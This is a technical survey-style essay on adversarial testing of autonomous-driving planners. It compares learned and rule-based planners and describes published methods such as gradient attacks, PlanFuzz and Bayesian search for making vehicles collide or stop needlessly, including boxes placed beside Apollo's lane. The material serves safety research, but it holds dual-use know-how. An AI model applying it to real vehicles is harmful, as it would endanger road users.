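The case against learned planners is mainly about collisions. Human drivers rarely get into dangerous situations, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to escape one. An adversary can deliberately create such a situation, for instance by cutting in front of the ego vehicle and braking. A purely learned planner has no written rule that guarantees a sensible response, so the car does whatever the network outputs for a scene unlike its training data. An adversary with a copy of the network can also calculate which change to the scene would make the output worse, because a neural network is differentiable, meaning that calculus gives the effect of each input on the output.

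### Few dangerous moments to learn from

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that safety-critical interactions make up less than 0.03 per cent of real driving time, or about one second per hour. At that rate, nuPlan's 1,300 hours of driving would contain less than 24 minutes of them.

Two end-to-end planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, had collision rates of 28.0 and 37.5 per cent in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs real street scenes and adds a car that the ego vehicle must avoid. In 95.9 per cent of DiffusionDrive's collisions, its perception had detected the other car, so the fault lay in planning. However, a car counted as detected if perception found it at least half the time, so some of these detections may have come late. DiffusionDrive collided in about 7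 per cent of runs with stationary cars, 57 per cent with oncoming cars and 50 per cent with cars from the side. Stationary cars are common in ordinary traffic and head-on encounters are rare, so the pattern fits the explanation that learned planners fail in situations that are rare in their training data, though an oncoming car is also harder to avoid.

Hand-written rules don't depend on examples, so IDM brakes for any vehicle in its lane, even if no recording contains a similar scene. Look describes a scene in which a car is stationary 20 metres ahead. UniAD's learned planner keeps driving and hits it after 4 seconds, while the best textbook planner, using the same perception, goes around it. Across 80 scenarios with a stationary car, UniAD's planner hit it in 31 and the textbook planner in 13. The advantage disappeared when the other car steered at the ego vehicle, because the textbook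 planner relied on UniAD's forecasts, which did not anticipate the swerve.

### Errors that compound

An imitation planner learns from situations that human drivers reached. A mistake puts it in a situation that those drivers mostly avoided, so its training offers less guidance and another mistake becomes more likely. The mismatch between training and actual driving is called distribution shift, and the resulting build-up of mistakes is called compounding error.

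Suppose a planner makes a mistake with probability ε at each of *H* decisions. If it always recovers at once, a drive contains about ε*H* bad moments. If it never recovers, one mistake spoils every moment that remains, and the expected total is at most

$$\varepsilon H+\varepsilon (H-1)+\dots+\varepsilon=\frac{\varepsilon H(H+1)}{2}$$

Over 15 seconds of driving, a planner that makes ten decisions a second with an error rate of ε = 0.001 per decision would have an average of 0.15 bad moments if it can recover from its errors, and up to 11 if it can't. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no learning algorithm can avoid this growth with the square of the number of decisions, *H*.

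Errors can grow even faster when actions are continuous, as steering and braking are. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with *H*, even in a system that naturally damps small disturbances. The proof uses a worst case built around two systems that the learner can't distinguish using its data, and a real planner may do much better. It also doesn't rule out better results from planners whose actions change abruptly, planners that commit to several actions at a time, or training data that cover a wide enough range of situations. In the paper's simulations, a diffusion model accumulated less error than plain imitation, and even less when it committed to several actions at once. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential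 Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) combines committing to several actions with more exploratory training data.

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested planners developed on nuPlan for these problems. The researchers first ran the planners, without retraining, on 1,182 scenarios from drone recordings of four German cities and San Francisco, with many more pedestrians and cyclists. The scores of imitation planners fell by up to 76 per cent. A separate test added random noise to the car's acceleration and steering. Imitation planners drifted persistently when the noise kept pushing the same way for about half a second, whereas the score of CaRL, which was trained by reinforcement learning, fell by at most 8 per cent even under strong noise. The rule-based PDM-Closed's score also fell substantially, typically because it made less progress, but it had the fewest collisions.

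No adversary took part in these tests, and someone on the street can't add noise to a car's steering. But an adversary only needs to cause the first disturbance. A cut-in that forces hard braking leaves the ego vehicle at a speed and distance that few recordings contain, and the planner's own errors may then be enough to cause a failure.

### Shortcuts

A network can also imitate drivers well with little regard for traffic. People mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so a planner can match them closely by copying the previous action or extrapolating its own speed. *Look* lists both among the known shortcuts, along with depending on the target point the planner is supposed to reach.

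On nuScenes, extrapolating from the car's own motion works well. Look reports that a small network given this motion but no camera images had an average open-loop error of 0.35 metres, against 0.66 metres for UniAD. This was partly a fault of the test, since about three-quarters of nuScenes is simple straight driving. *Driving on Memory* (2026) explains that a newer benchmark, NAVSIM, filters out near-trivial scenes and scores a short simulation in which other traffic doesn't react. On NAVSIM, the car's own motion is no longer enough to compete. But *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still calls shortcut learning an open challenge, and extends the concern to driving models that give their reasons in words. It notes that, among those models, correct answers about cause and effect aren't associated with better trajectories.

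Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, measured how much VAD, an end-to-end planner, depends on its speed reading by falsifying that reading. Setting it to zero raised VAD's average open-loop error from 0.61 to 5.54 metres and lowered its score in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark built on CARLA, from 44.35 to 14.63. Halving the reading lowered the score by only about three points. The researchers' redesign, which processes the scene separately from the car's speed, scored 49.47 with a correct reading but still fell to 19.91 with a reading of zero.

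A false speed reading would also mislead a hand-written rule. In the earlier worked example, IDM brakes lightly, at −0.38 m/s², but if its own speed were read as zero, it would accelerate at about 1 m/s² towards the car ahead. An adversary on the road can exploit the shortcut without falsifying the speed. A planner that relies on its own speed tends to continue its current motion, so the adversary only has to make that motion dangerous, for example by stopping just ahead.

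Planners can also learn shortcuts that involve particular objects. Guo, Chen and colleagues (*CADET*, 2026) deleted one detected object at a time from SparseDrive's internal description of the scene and measured how far the planned trajectory moved. They used a formula based on time to collision, the car's path and the type of object to determine whether the object could physically have mattered. On average, relevant objects moved the plan 9.5 times as far as irrelevant ones. In individual frames, however, the most influential irrelevant object moved the plan as far as a relevant one. Suppressing the suspect objects changed the standard open-loop errors by less than 0.1 metres, so a developer who relied on those errors wouldn't notice the problem.

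This is the closest parallel in learned planners to the boxes beside Apollo's lane. If a harmless roadside object can shift the plan, an adversary might use one to cause an unnecessary stop. Guo and colleagues edited the planner's internal data in open loop and did not test such an attack. Their formula may also label some objects harmless that a careful driver would heed, such as a parked van that could hide a pedestrian.

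### Abrupt choices between trajectories

A planner that drives the highest-scoring of several candidate trajectories changes its decision where two candidates tie. If *s*ᵢ(*x*) is the score of candidate *i* in scene *x*, the change in the scene needed to flip the decision from *i* to *j* is roughly

$$\frac{s_i(x)-s_j(x)}{\lVert\nabla\,(s_i-s_j)(x)\rVert}$$

An adversary's job is therefore easy when two candidates score almost equally, or when a small change in the scene strongly affects their scores.

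Averaging the candidates would remove the jump but reduce driving performance. In *DRIFT* (2026), a learned component that weighted 48 proposals according to the scene scored 89.6 on NAVSIM, compared with 85.1 for a plain average of the same proposals.

*SanD-Planner* (2026) reports a problem with repeated choices in a navigation robot rather than a car. When the learned planner picked the best candidate afresh at every step, without information about its previous plan, it kept switching between passing a pillar on the left and on the right. Its collisions frequently happened near such symmetrical obstacles. Supplying the previous plan as an input made the path steadier.

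A learned planner can therefore switch as suddenly as Apollo's lane check, but its switching point shifts with everything else in the scene.

### Attacks on the planner's input

Two 2026 studies changed the data inside the car but not the traffic around it. They show how sensitive a learned planner can be to such changes, but their results can't be compared directly with attacks on a rule's threshold.

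In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained three models on recordings from crossings in Ingolstadt, Germany. Two used behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, one with a simple network and one with a transformer. The third used a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which is meant to recover the goals behind human driving as well as copy it. All three received the same 97 numbers describing the ego vehicle, its lane and the ten nearest road users, and predicted the ego vehicle's movement over the next 20 time steps.

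The researchers ran the models live in an Audi Q8 without letting them steer it. They then changed each of the 97 numbers by up to 0.05, using the network's gradient to increase the error. Without an attack, every model's errors stayed below 0.09 metres at every crossing. A single gradient step raised the error at the end of the predicted trajectory to between 1.9 and 3.0 metres. Ten smaller steps raised it much further:

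| Model | Crossing 1 | Crossing 2 | Crossing 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, simple network | 5.3 m | 8.0 m | 5.9 m | 6.4 m |
| Behaviour cloning, transformer | 6.8 m | 5.4 m | 6.8 m | 6.3 m |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 5.8 m | 8.0 m | 5.3 m | 6.4 m |

Mohan and colleagues conclude that models with similar ordinary accuracy can differ greatly in robustness. The models' errors differ at each crossing, but each model did best at one of the three and their average errors are almost identical, so no model was more robust overall. The stronger finding is that high ordinary accuracy did not indicate robustness, since errors of a few centimetres grew to 5 to 8 metres.

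The changes are also larger than 0.05 sounds, because the researchers applied the same limit to every number regardless of its unit. A distance can change by only 5 centimetres, but the same change in lane curvature, in the usual unit of one over metres, turns a straight lane into a bend with a 20-metre radius. Any planner that trusted such a reading would steer off the road. The hand-written planner that Roberts and colleagues attacked also did badly when its position was wrong by 20 to 25 centimetres.

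*Off the Rails* altered camera images to influence the planners' choice among candidates, using full access to the four planners' networks. At-fault collision rates on NAVSIM rose from between 1 and 11 per cent without an attack to between 26 and 51 per cent. Simulated patches on other vehicles had a much smaller effect, though each patch had to work across many scenes. DiffusionDrive's collision rate rose from 1.3 to 13.6 per cent, and the other three planners' rates ended between 3 and 11 per cent.

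According to the study, the gaps between candidates' scores are often small, which fits the point about abrupt choices. But the results apply only to planners without a separate check, and Waymo and several other companies describe planners that have one.

### Attacks through traffic

An adversary who only drives another car faces the same constraints against either kind of planner, so these attacks allow a fairer comparison. The cut-in and braking attack in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* is of this kind, and it needed no access to the planners' inner workings. The two planners were Diffusion Planner, an existing model, and the researchers' own variant of it. Their results in the 25 nuPlan scenes were as follows:

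| Measure | Diffusion Planner, no attack | Diffusion Planner, attacked | Variant, no attack | Variant, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan score | 80.5 | 67.3 | 84.7 | 54.0 |
| At-fault collisions | 4% | 23% | 4% | 26% |
| Time to collision within bounds | 91% | 87% | 96% | 70% |

The variant did better on the ordinary scenes but lost about 31 points under attack, against 13 for the other planner. The researchers conclude that a better benchmark score doesn't guarantee robustness. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The planners' collision rates under attack differed by three percentage points, which is less than one of the 25 scenes. The variant also wasn't clearly the better planner. In six larger nuPlan tests of the same two models, it won three by less than half a point and lost three by roughly three points. The researchers also picked the 25 scenes by hand, using criteria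 fixed in advance, and acknowledge that they can't rule out selection bias. The more solid result is that at-fault collisions rose from 4 per cent to about a quarter for both planners.

*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* tested two learned planners on avoidable scenarios only. The planners failed 5 to 15 percentage points more often than in the original scenes, and almost all the added failures were at-fault collisions with the attacker. In 64 cases where the vehicle ahead braked, a harsher attack setting raised one planner's failure rate from 13 to 42 per cent. A deterministic planner included for reference also failed 7 points more often under attack, but it ran in a different simulation framework, so its result isn't directly comparable.

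### Following the gradient

Neither of those two studies needed the planner's gradient. Researchers have used gradient-based traffic attacks against an imitation-trained driver since at least *KING* (2022). These attacks are harder to use on end-to-end planners, which take camera images as input, because the gradient calculation would have to run through the software that renders every frame.

Seyam and colleagues avoided the renderer by copying the part of the planner that turns an internal description of the scene into a trajectory, and training a small adapter to supply that description from the true positions of cars and lanes. They could then adjust the attacker's acceleration and steering step by step so that it would reach a point on the ego vehicle's planned path at the same time as the ego vehicle, while staying on the road and within physical limits. They searched separately for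 an escape that began a second after the attack and cleared the attacker by at least 4 metres, and discarded the 15 per cent of attacks that had none.

Finding 50 scenes took about 30 GPU-hours per planner. The researchers estimate that a gradient-free search using the real planner would have taken about 4,300. Nearly all of that time would have gone to rendering images for every attempt. A gradient-free search on the same copy of the planner would also have avoided this rendering, so the comparison doesn't show how much the gradient itself helps.

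An adversary can also use gradients against a rule-based planner built on a smooth formula such as IDM, which can be differentiated. Seyam and colleagues cite an earlier method, STRIVE, that altered traffic until a rule-based planner crashed. A yes-or-no threshold has no useful gradient, but anyone with the code can read it. PlanFuzz used the comparisons in Apollo's code to measure how close a scene was to triggering a stop. Access to a planner's internals therefore helps an adversary against both kinds of planner, so the gradient is the weakest part of the case against learned ones.

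### Better training, random outputs and hidden networks

The most serious objection is that distribution shift comes from imitating limited data, and learned planners don't have to be trained that way. More recordings help, but unevenly. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, Diffusion Planner scored 55.9 on a set of hard scenarios after training on 250,000 examples, 51.9 after 650,000 and 69.3 after a million. The researchers' variant scored 62.7, 66.3 and 65.9 with the same amounts of data. Extra recordings consist mostly of ordinary driving, and an adversary can still choose the situations that remain rare.

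Closed-loop training addresses the cause more directly because the planner encounters the consequences of its own mistakes and can learn to recover. CaRL's performance drops only slightly under noise, which suggests that this works. Retraining on adversarial scenes also roughly halved the collision rates of SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. The case for greater exploitability is therefore much stronger for planners trained only by imitation than for learned planners in general. However, random noise is a milder test than an adversary that searches for the worst disturbance, and closed-loop training covers only the behaviour that the simulated traffic produces.

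An adversary can exploit a learned planner with random outputs by trying repeatedly, even though a scene that makes a diffusion planner crash once may not do so again. If a scene makes the planner fail with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.3, five attempts give an 83 per cent chance of at least one failure. Randomness also barely changed *DRIFT*'s average NAVSIM score, which stayed between 89.48 and 89.64 over ten random seeds, although a steady average could hide different outcomes in individual scenes. The failure rates of the learned planners in the avoidable scenarios are averages over four runs per scenario, so they don't depend on a single unlucky draw. Randomness does deny the adversary a trick that works every time on every car, which is what makes Apollo's boxes attractive.

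Finally, an adversary can attack a learned planner without having its network, which outsiders rarely do, and without finding its weak points by reading the weights, which no one can do. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists several black-box attacks that rely on repeated queries or on generated traffic. An adversary can also prepare an attack on one planner and use it on another, as with the attack policy in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*. In *World Models as Adversaries*, learned adversarial traffic lowered the scores of all seven planners tested, from an average of 70.24 to 67.46. The drop was modest and affected rule-based planners too, so it doesn't count against learned planners in particular. Transfer also has limits. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell by 18.3 points after training on scenes that Seyam and colleagues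 had generated against it, but by only 6.7 points after training on scenes generated against SparseDrive. Many of DiffusionDrive's weaknesses therefore seem to be specific to it, and an adversary without access to it would have to find those by trial and error.

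## Whether a sharp threshold is easier to find

An adversary using trial and error finds a failure faster when each failed attempt shows how close it came. If a planner brakes a little harder as the scene gets worse, the adversary can use that response to guide its search. A planner with a threshold drives on unchanged until the scene crosses the threshold, and then it stops. This abrupt change makes a rule's failure repeatable, but it may also make the failure harder to find.

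### The search as an optimisation

A scenario generator describes a scene with a list of numbers θ, such as the position of each box or the attacker's acceleration at each moment. A set Θ of permitted values keeps the scene physically possible, and sometimes also plausible, for example when the attacker's motion comes from a learned traffic model, as in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*. The simulator runs the planner π in the scene, and a score *J* measures how badly the drive went. The search looks for

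$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\;J\big(\mathrm{Sim}(\pi,\theta)\big)$$

within a budget of *N* runs.

How hard the search is depends largely on the shape of *J*. A tester looking for collisions can score the smallest distance between the two cars, which usually changes gradually even if the planner contains thresholds. Unnecessary stops have no equally natural measure, because the car either keeps going or stops. Finding the stops blamed mainly on rule-based planners therefore differs in difficulty from finding the collisions blamed mainly on learned ones.

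### Two boxes placed at random

In a lane 2.7 metres wide, Apollo's lane check reports a blockage when the two boxes' distances from their lane lines add up to less than 0.21 metres. Suppose a tester doesn't know this and places each box at random between 0 and 2 metres outside its line. The possible placements form a square with an area of 4 square metres. Those that block the lane form a triangle in one corner, with two sides of 0.21 metres. Their share is

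$$\frac{0.21^{2}/2}{2^{2}}\approx 0.0055$$

or about one placement in 180. The tester needs 180 runs on average, and about 540 for a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure. Trying one box at a time never works, because blocking the lane takes two.

The tester can't tell from an unsuccessful run whether the placement almost worked, because the car drives through in exactly the same way when both boxes are 12 centimetres from their lines as when they are 2 metres away. Each further condition makes the search longer. The boxes must also stand within about 5 metres of each other along the road. If each lands at random on an 80-metre stretch, only 12 per cent of pairs are close enough, and the share of successful placements drops to about one in 1,500.

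Once the tester has a failing scene, however, the jump makes it easy to locate the boundary by bisection, repeatedly testing the midpoint between a scene that passes and one that fails. The car stops when both boxes touch their lines and drives when both are 2 metres out. It also drives at 1 metre, 50 centimetres, 25 centimetres and 12.5 centimetres, but stops at 6.25 centimetres. Three more runs narrow the boundary to between 10.2 and 10.9 centimetres (the exact value is 10.5). This takes eight midpoint runs, and each further run halves the remaining uncertainty.

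Bisection needs only a yes-or-no result, so it works equally well on a learned planner's decision boundary if the planner is deterministic. With a diffusion planner, the tester would have to run each midpoint several times. Either way, bisection finds one point on the boundary, and mapping the rest takes many more runs.

Random placement is also a poor strategy for anyone who knows a little about driving software. A tester who suspects that the planner keeps a side buffer would put the boxes as close to the lane as the test rules allow, and the car would stop on the first run.

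### Random and evolutionary search

Random search needs no access to the planner beyond seeing what the car does. If the planner fails in a share *p* of scenes, random search takes about 1/*p* runs to find a failure, whether the planner responds smoothly or in steps.

Evolutionary search starts with a random population of scenes, keeps those with the best scores, and varies and recombines them. It too can treat the planner as a black box, but it needs scores that differ between scenes. If the score only records whether the car stopped, every scene scores zero until the first failure, so there are no better scenes to select. Wan and colleagues faced this problem with PlanFuzz, the tool that found the weaknesses in Apollo and Autoware, and solved it by taking a graded score from inside the planner's code.

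### PlanFuzz's distance

A threshold in code is a comparison of two numbers. Its result is yes or no, but the difference between the numbers shows how close the result is to changing. PlanFuzz uses this difference as follows:

1. An engineer marks the places in the code where the planner decides to stop. This took one of the researchers less than an hour.
2. The tool works backwards from those places to find every comparison that can influence the decision, and counts the steps between each comparison and the stop.
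3. During each run, it records the numbers on both sides of every such comparison.
4. It combines the differences into one distance, and the evolutionary search keeps the scenes in which this distance is smallest.

The distance is

$$D=\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{direct}}C_p\,d_p\;+\;c\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{indirect}}C_p\,d_p$$

Here *C*ₚ is the number of steps from comparison *p* to the stop. The value *d*ₚ is 1 if the comparison never ran. Otherwise it is the smallest difference between the two compared numbers in this run, divided by the largest seen so far, with an adjustment for how often each outcome occurred. Direct comparisons control the stop, while indirect ones only affect data the planner uses later. The constant *c* gives indirect comparisons less weight, because the tool can't determine which of their outcomes brings the stop closer.

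In the two-box example, the direct comparison is between the free space and the car's width. An indirect comparison checks which side of the lane's centre an object is on. The table, derived from Apollo's rule, shows the results of both comparisons when one box touches its line and the other, half a metre wide, moves closer.

| Second box's distance from its line | Decision | Free space minus car width | Box's centre to lane's centre |
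|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 m | drive | 0.19 m | 3.60 m |
| 1.00 m | drive | 0.19 m | 2.60 m |
| 0.40 m | drive | 0.19 m | 2.00 m |
| 0.30 m | drive | 0.09 m | 1.90 m |
| 0.22 m | drive | 0.01 m | 1.82 m |
| 0.20 m | stop | −0.01 m | 1.80 m |

The decision gives no sign that it is about to change. The free space does, but only once a box is within 0.4 metres of the line. In 64 per cent of random placements neither box is that close, so the free space alone would often give the search no direction. The side check can guide the search in those placements because the distance it measures keeps shrinking as a box approaches.

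To measure how much each part of the design contributes, Wan and colleagues removed the parts in turn and ran every version ten times, for up to 24 hours each. One version placed objects at random instead of using the distance. Another kept the distance but no longer moved objects to permitted positions. The table gives the average time to find each of three weaknesses, and the average over all nine.

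| Weakness | Full PlanFuzz | Without the distance | Without enforced constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, boxes beside the lane | 165 s | 1,278 s | 276 s |
| Apollo, car following closely | 19 s | 21 s | 117 s |
| Autoware, boxes beside the lane | 53 s | 193 s | 327 s |
| Average of all nine | 46 s | 208 s | 165 s |

Removing the distance made the search 4.5 times slower on average, and removing the constraints made it 3.6 times slower. A general-purpose testing tool with neither feature found none of the nine weaknesses in 24 hours.

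The average overstates the typical benefit of the distance, because most of that average comes from Apollo's boxes. Over the other eight weaknesses, random placement took only about 2.4 times as long. The distance helps most when two objects have to be in the right place together. The distance made no significant difference for the following car, which only has to drive normally.

PlanFuzz is fast partly because it runs only the planner, on single recorded moments, instead of simulating whole drives. It works well on sharp thresholds, but it needs the source code. It also doesn't transfer directly to a neural network, which has few meaningful comparisons to trace. Wan and colleagues suggest that the network's gradient could replace the distance PlanFuzz uses.

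### Black-box optimisation

Without the code, a tester can still learn more from past runs than random search does. Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021), in *AdvSim*, compared several ways of doing so. Their tool takes a recorded traffic scene and proceeds as follows:

1. It picks a nearby vehicle and changes its starting state, acceleration and steering within physical limits.
2. It replaces the resulting path with the nearest one from a set of feasible paths. These stay on the road and don't hit other vehicles or cut off the route that the human driver took, so the ego vehicle always has a safe option.
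3. It regenerates the lidar data to match the new path and runs the complete driving system.
4. It scores the system's plan by how far it departs from the human driver's route and how badly it collides.
5. A search algorithm uses the scores so far to choose the next change.

The researchers tried five search algorithms against P3, a learned end-to-end planner.

| Search algorithm | Scenes with a collision | Runs per scene |
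|---|---|---|
| None (original scenes) | 8.5% | – |
| Bayesian optimisation | 28.5% | 75 |
| Genetic algorithm | 23.3% | 1,600 |
| NES (estimates the gradient) | 19.1% | 400 |
| Random steps, keeping improvements | 14.7% | 100 |
| Bandit-TD (estimates the gradient) | 14.6% | 100 |

Bayesian optimisation did best with the fewest runs. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses the model to predict the score of an untried scene and how uncertain that prediction is. It then tries a scene that combines a high predicted score with high uncertainty. NES and Bandit-TD instead run slightly different versions of a scene to estimate how small changes affect the score, then change the scene in the direction that raises it.

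Wang and colleagues attribute the ranking to the small number of parameters and to a score that doesn't change smoothly, which makes its slope hard to estimate. P3 is a learned planner, so the score can change unevenly even without hand-written rules. Some of the unevenness probably came from the tool itself. It drew its feasible paths from a finite sample, so a slight change in the parameters could have no effect or switch the attacker to a different path.

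The percentages also need some caution because the study elsewhere reports 32.0 per cent for what appears to be the same Bayesian search. The system planned five seconds ahead from one second of data and, because the test was open loop, couldn't revise its plan as the attacker moved. Adding attackers didn't reliably raise the collision rate, which was 33.5 per cent with two altered vehicles but 26.9 per cent with five, perhaps because feasible combinations of paths became harder to find.

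A lone step would be much harder for Bayesian optimisation to find. If its first 75 placements of Apollo's boxes were no better than random, there would be a two-in-three chance that the car drove through every time. The 75 scores would then be identical and give no basis for choosing where to search next, except to try places that hadn't been tried. Black-box optimisation works when the score is graded, even if it is a little rough, but a score that is flat almost everywhere doesn't show which direction to search in.

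### Gradients through rules, simulators and planners

A gradient gives the direction in which to change every parameter at once, so it is most valuable when there are many of them. An if-then rule blocks it. As Andelfinger (2021), in *Differentiable Agent-Based Simulation for Gradient-Guided Simulation-Based Optimization*, explains, the derivative of a threshold is zero everywhere except at the threshold itself, where it is infinite. The remedy is to replace the step with a smooth curve. For Apollo's check, with free space *F*, that could be

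$$\text{blocked}\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{\,k(F-2.11)}}$$

where *k* sets the steepness. With *k* = 20 per metre, the value rises from 0.02 to 0.14 to 0.45 as the spare width shrinks from 19 to 9 to 1 centimetre, and the search can follow this rise. With *k* = 200 the curve is closer to the real rule, but at 9 centimetres it is still practically zero. A gentle curve therefore gives more guidance but represents the planner less accurately, and the tester has to confirm any failure on the original code. The smoothing must also cover the earlier steps in which distant boxes have no effect on *F*.

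Andelfinger applied this technique to traffic simulations. IDM was easy to differentiate, but lane changes and traffic lights needed smooth substitutes. Even finding the vehicle ahead took a lot of computation, because each vehicle had to consider all the others, so only some parts of the larger simulations were differentiable. Gradient-based search did substantially better than gradient-free search on problems with many traffic lights to time. *Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches* (Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger, 2023) develops more general ways of computing gradients for programs with if-then branches. Neither study involved attacking a driving planner, but they show that hand-written rules don't rule out gradient search for someone who has the code and is willing to adapt it.

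Learned planners can need the same treatment. DiffusionDrive scores several trajectories and drives the best one, and Seyam and colleagues had to soften that choice before they could differentiate their copy of the planner. They also found that gradient search tends to rediscover the same failure, so they sorted attacks into a grid by approach angle and time gap at contact, and kept the closest attack in each cell. They allowed 60 optimisations per scene, each of 40 steps.

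For collisions, the most useful gradient may bypass the planner. *KING* attacked AIM-BEV, an imitation planner that receives a top-down map of the traffic. The attackers' steering and acceleration affect their distance to the ego vehicle directly, by moving the attackers, and indirectly, by changing what the planner observes and therefore how the ego vehicle drives. *KING* calculates only the direct effect, using a simple model of how cars move, but still runs the planner in closed loop at every iteration.

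Each search had 180 seconds of computing time per route. Using only the direct effect, *KING* produced a collision in 82.5 per cent of cases. Adding the gradient through the planner lowered this to 75.8 per cent, because each iteration took longer and the time limit allowed only about 55 iterations instead of 95. The best gradient-free method, an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES, reached 68.3 per cent. Random search reached 66.7 per cent and Bayesian optimisation 65.0 per cent.

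Bayesian optimisation clearly won in *AdvSim* but did slightly worse than random search in *KING*, probably because *KING* has so many parameters. It chooses two values for each attacker at 80 moments, which makes 160 parameters for one car and 640 for four, and a statistical model needs far more data in so many dimensions. The difference between the methods matters less than the high collision rate for random search, which fits about 130 attempts into the budget. This planner was easy to crash even without a good search method. A rule-based expert driver could not find a solution to about a fifth of the scenarios, so not all of these collisions count as exploits.

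*KING*'s shortcut doesn't require a differentiable planner, so in principle it also works against rule-based planners. The researchers expect the gradient through the planner to matter more once planners are harder to make crash. *ReGentS* (2024) includes that gradient. It uses Waymax, a differentiable simulator, to compute exact gradients with the same type of planner on recorded Waymo traffic.

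The shortcut doesn't work for unnecessary stops, however. An attacker can get closer to the ego vehicle by steering towards it, whatever the planner does, but it can make the ego vehicle stop only by changing the planner's decision. The gradient then has to pass through the planner, where a threshold blocks it. Gradient search therefore works for collisions with either kind of planner, but for unnecessary stops only if the planner is smooth or has been smoothed.

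### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

The methods described so far search for a single scene. Reinforcement learning instead trains an attacker to choose each action based on the current traffic, and rewards it when the planner comes closer to failing. This approach doesn't need the planner's code or gradients, but training takes many simulated drives.

The extra effort doesn't always help. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) repeated an earlier study in which a tester called MORLOT had outperformed random testing. Both methods controlled a car ahead, a pedestrian and the weather in CARLA, with the goal of making TransFuser, a learned end-to-end system, break six requirements. Each method had 20 four-hour runs in each of three situations.

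The earlier comparison had been unfair, because a software setting made the random tester miss most collisions. With the same collision detection for both, the advantage disappeared:

| Average violations per run | Straight road | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLOT | 6.15 | 16.35 | 5.45 |
| Random testing | 6.20 | 15.35 | 5.30 |
| Random testing, collision sensors off | 1.70 | 5.50 | 1.10 |

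MORLOT's rewards were graded for five of the six requirements. For a collision, the reward was one divided by the distance, rising from 0.1 at 10 metres to 1 at 1 metre, then jumping to a million on impact. For traffic violations such as running a red light, MORLOT received no reward until the violation happened. It found one such violation in 20 runs on the straight road and one in 20 on the left turn, where random testing found none. On the right turn, the two methods performed almost equally. This fits the idea that an attacker learns little from step-shaped rewards, but MORLOT did no better with the graded rewards, so the shape of the reward can't fully explain the results.

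Giamattei and colleagues also blame conflicting rewards and a learning method that sorts continuous measurements into coarse categories. They replaced that method with a neural network trained on one goal at a time, which learned an effective strategy in most situations and significantly outperformed random testing.

Attackers can also learn from a step-shaped reward if failures are common enough. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) trained an attacker against a learned ego vehicle in a simple highway simulator. The attacker received 1 if only the ego vehicle crashed, 0.5 if both did, −1 if only the attacker did, and 0 otherwise. The researchers saved the drives in which the ego vehicle failed and used them to balance the training data, so that uneventful drives didn't dominate it. The ego vehicle's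 performance dropped, but the paper includes no comparison with random search. Saving failures helps only after some have occurred, and an attacker whose only goal was to get Apollo's boxes right might go hundreds of attempts without a reward.

### When a threshold is easy to find

Apollo and Autoware both stop abruptly for boxes beside the lane, but Autoware's weakness is far easier to find. The trick works against Autoware on roads up to 4.35 metres wide, so in a 2.7-metre lane the boxes' distances from their lines can total up to 1.65 metres, compared with 0.21 for Apollo. If each box again lands at random between 0 and 2 metres from its line, about 34 per cent of placements stop Autoware, so finding one takes three attempts on average, compared with 180 for Apollo. PlanFuzz's version without the distance also found Autoware's weakness sooner, in 193 seconds compared with 1,278 for Apollo's,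 though these times also depend on how fast each planner runs.

For an adversary without the code, the main obstacle is therefore how few scenes trigger the failure. A sharp threshold makes the search harder because it removes the clues that would lead the adversary to those scenes. A threshold is easy to find if it is so overcautious that many scenes trigger it, or if one ordinary action is enough, such as following closely, but hard to find if the margin is nearly right and several objects have to be in place at once. With the code, PlanFuzz found even the Apollo failure involving boxes in less than three minutes.

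The size of the failing region also matters for learned planners. AIM-BEV collided in two-thirds of cases under random search, so an adversary hardly needed its gradient. This weakens the claim that thresholds make rule-based planners easier to search. It doesn't make AIM-BEV more exploitable than Apollo, because the attacks on AIM-BEV controlled moving cars to cause collisions, while those on Apollo used stationary boxes to make the car stop. A threshold mainly helps an adversary after the first failure, when a few more runs show how far the boxes can be moved and still stop the car.

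## Generating realistic attacks with learned traffic models

A search that rewards only collisions tends to find attackers that nobody would meet on a road. The quickest way to hit the ego vehicle is usually to steer straight at it, if necessary across a kerb or a lane of oncoming traffic. Limits on steering and acceleration don't prevent this, because a real car can make these manoeuvres. Researchers learn little about the planner from such a crash, so many of them restrict the search with a model trained on recorded driving, which keeps the traffic close to what human drivers did.

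Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, measured how much this helps. Their method, STRIVE, searches with a traffic model. For comparison, they also optimised one attacker's motion directly, with penalties for harsh acceleration and for hitting other things but no traffic model. The ego vehicle simply replayed its recorded path. In the scenes where both methods caused a crash, the attackers compared as follows:

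| Measure | Without a traffic model | STRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's average acceleration | 2.00 m/s² | 0.98 m/s² |
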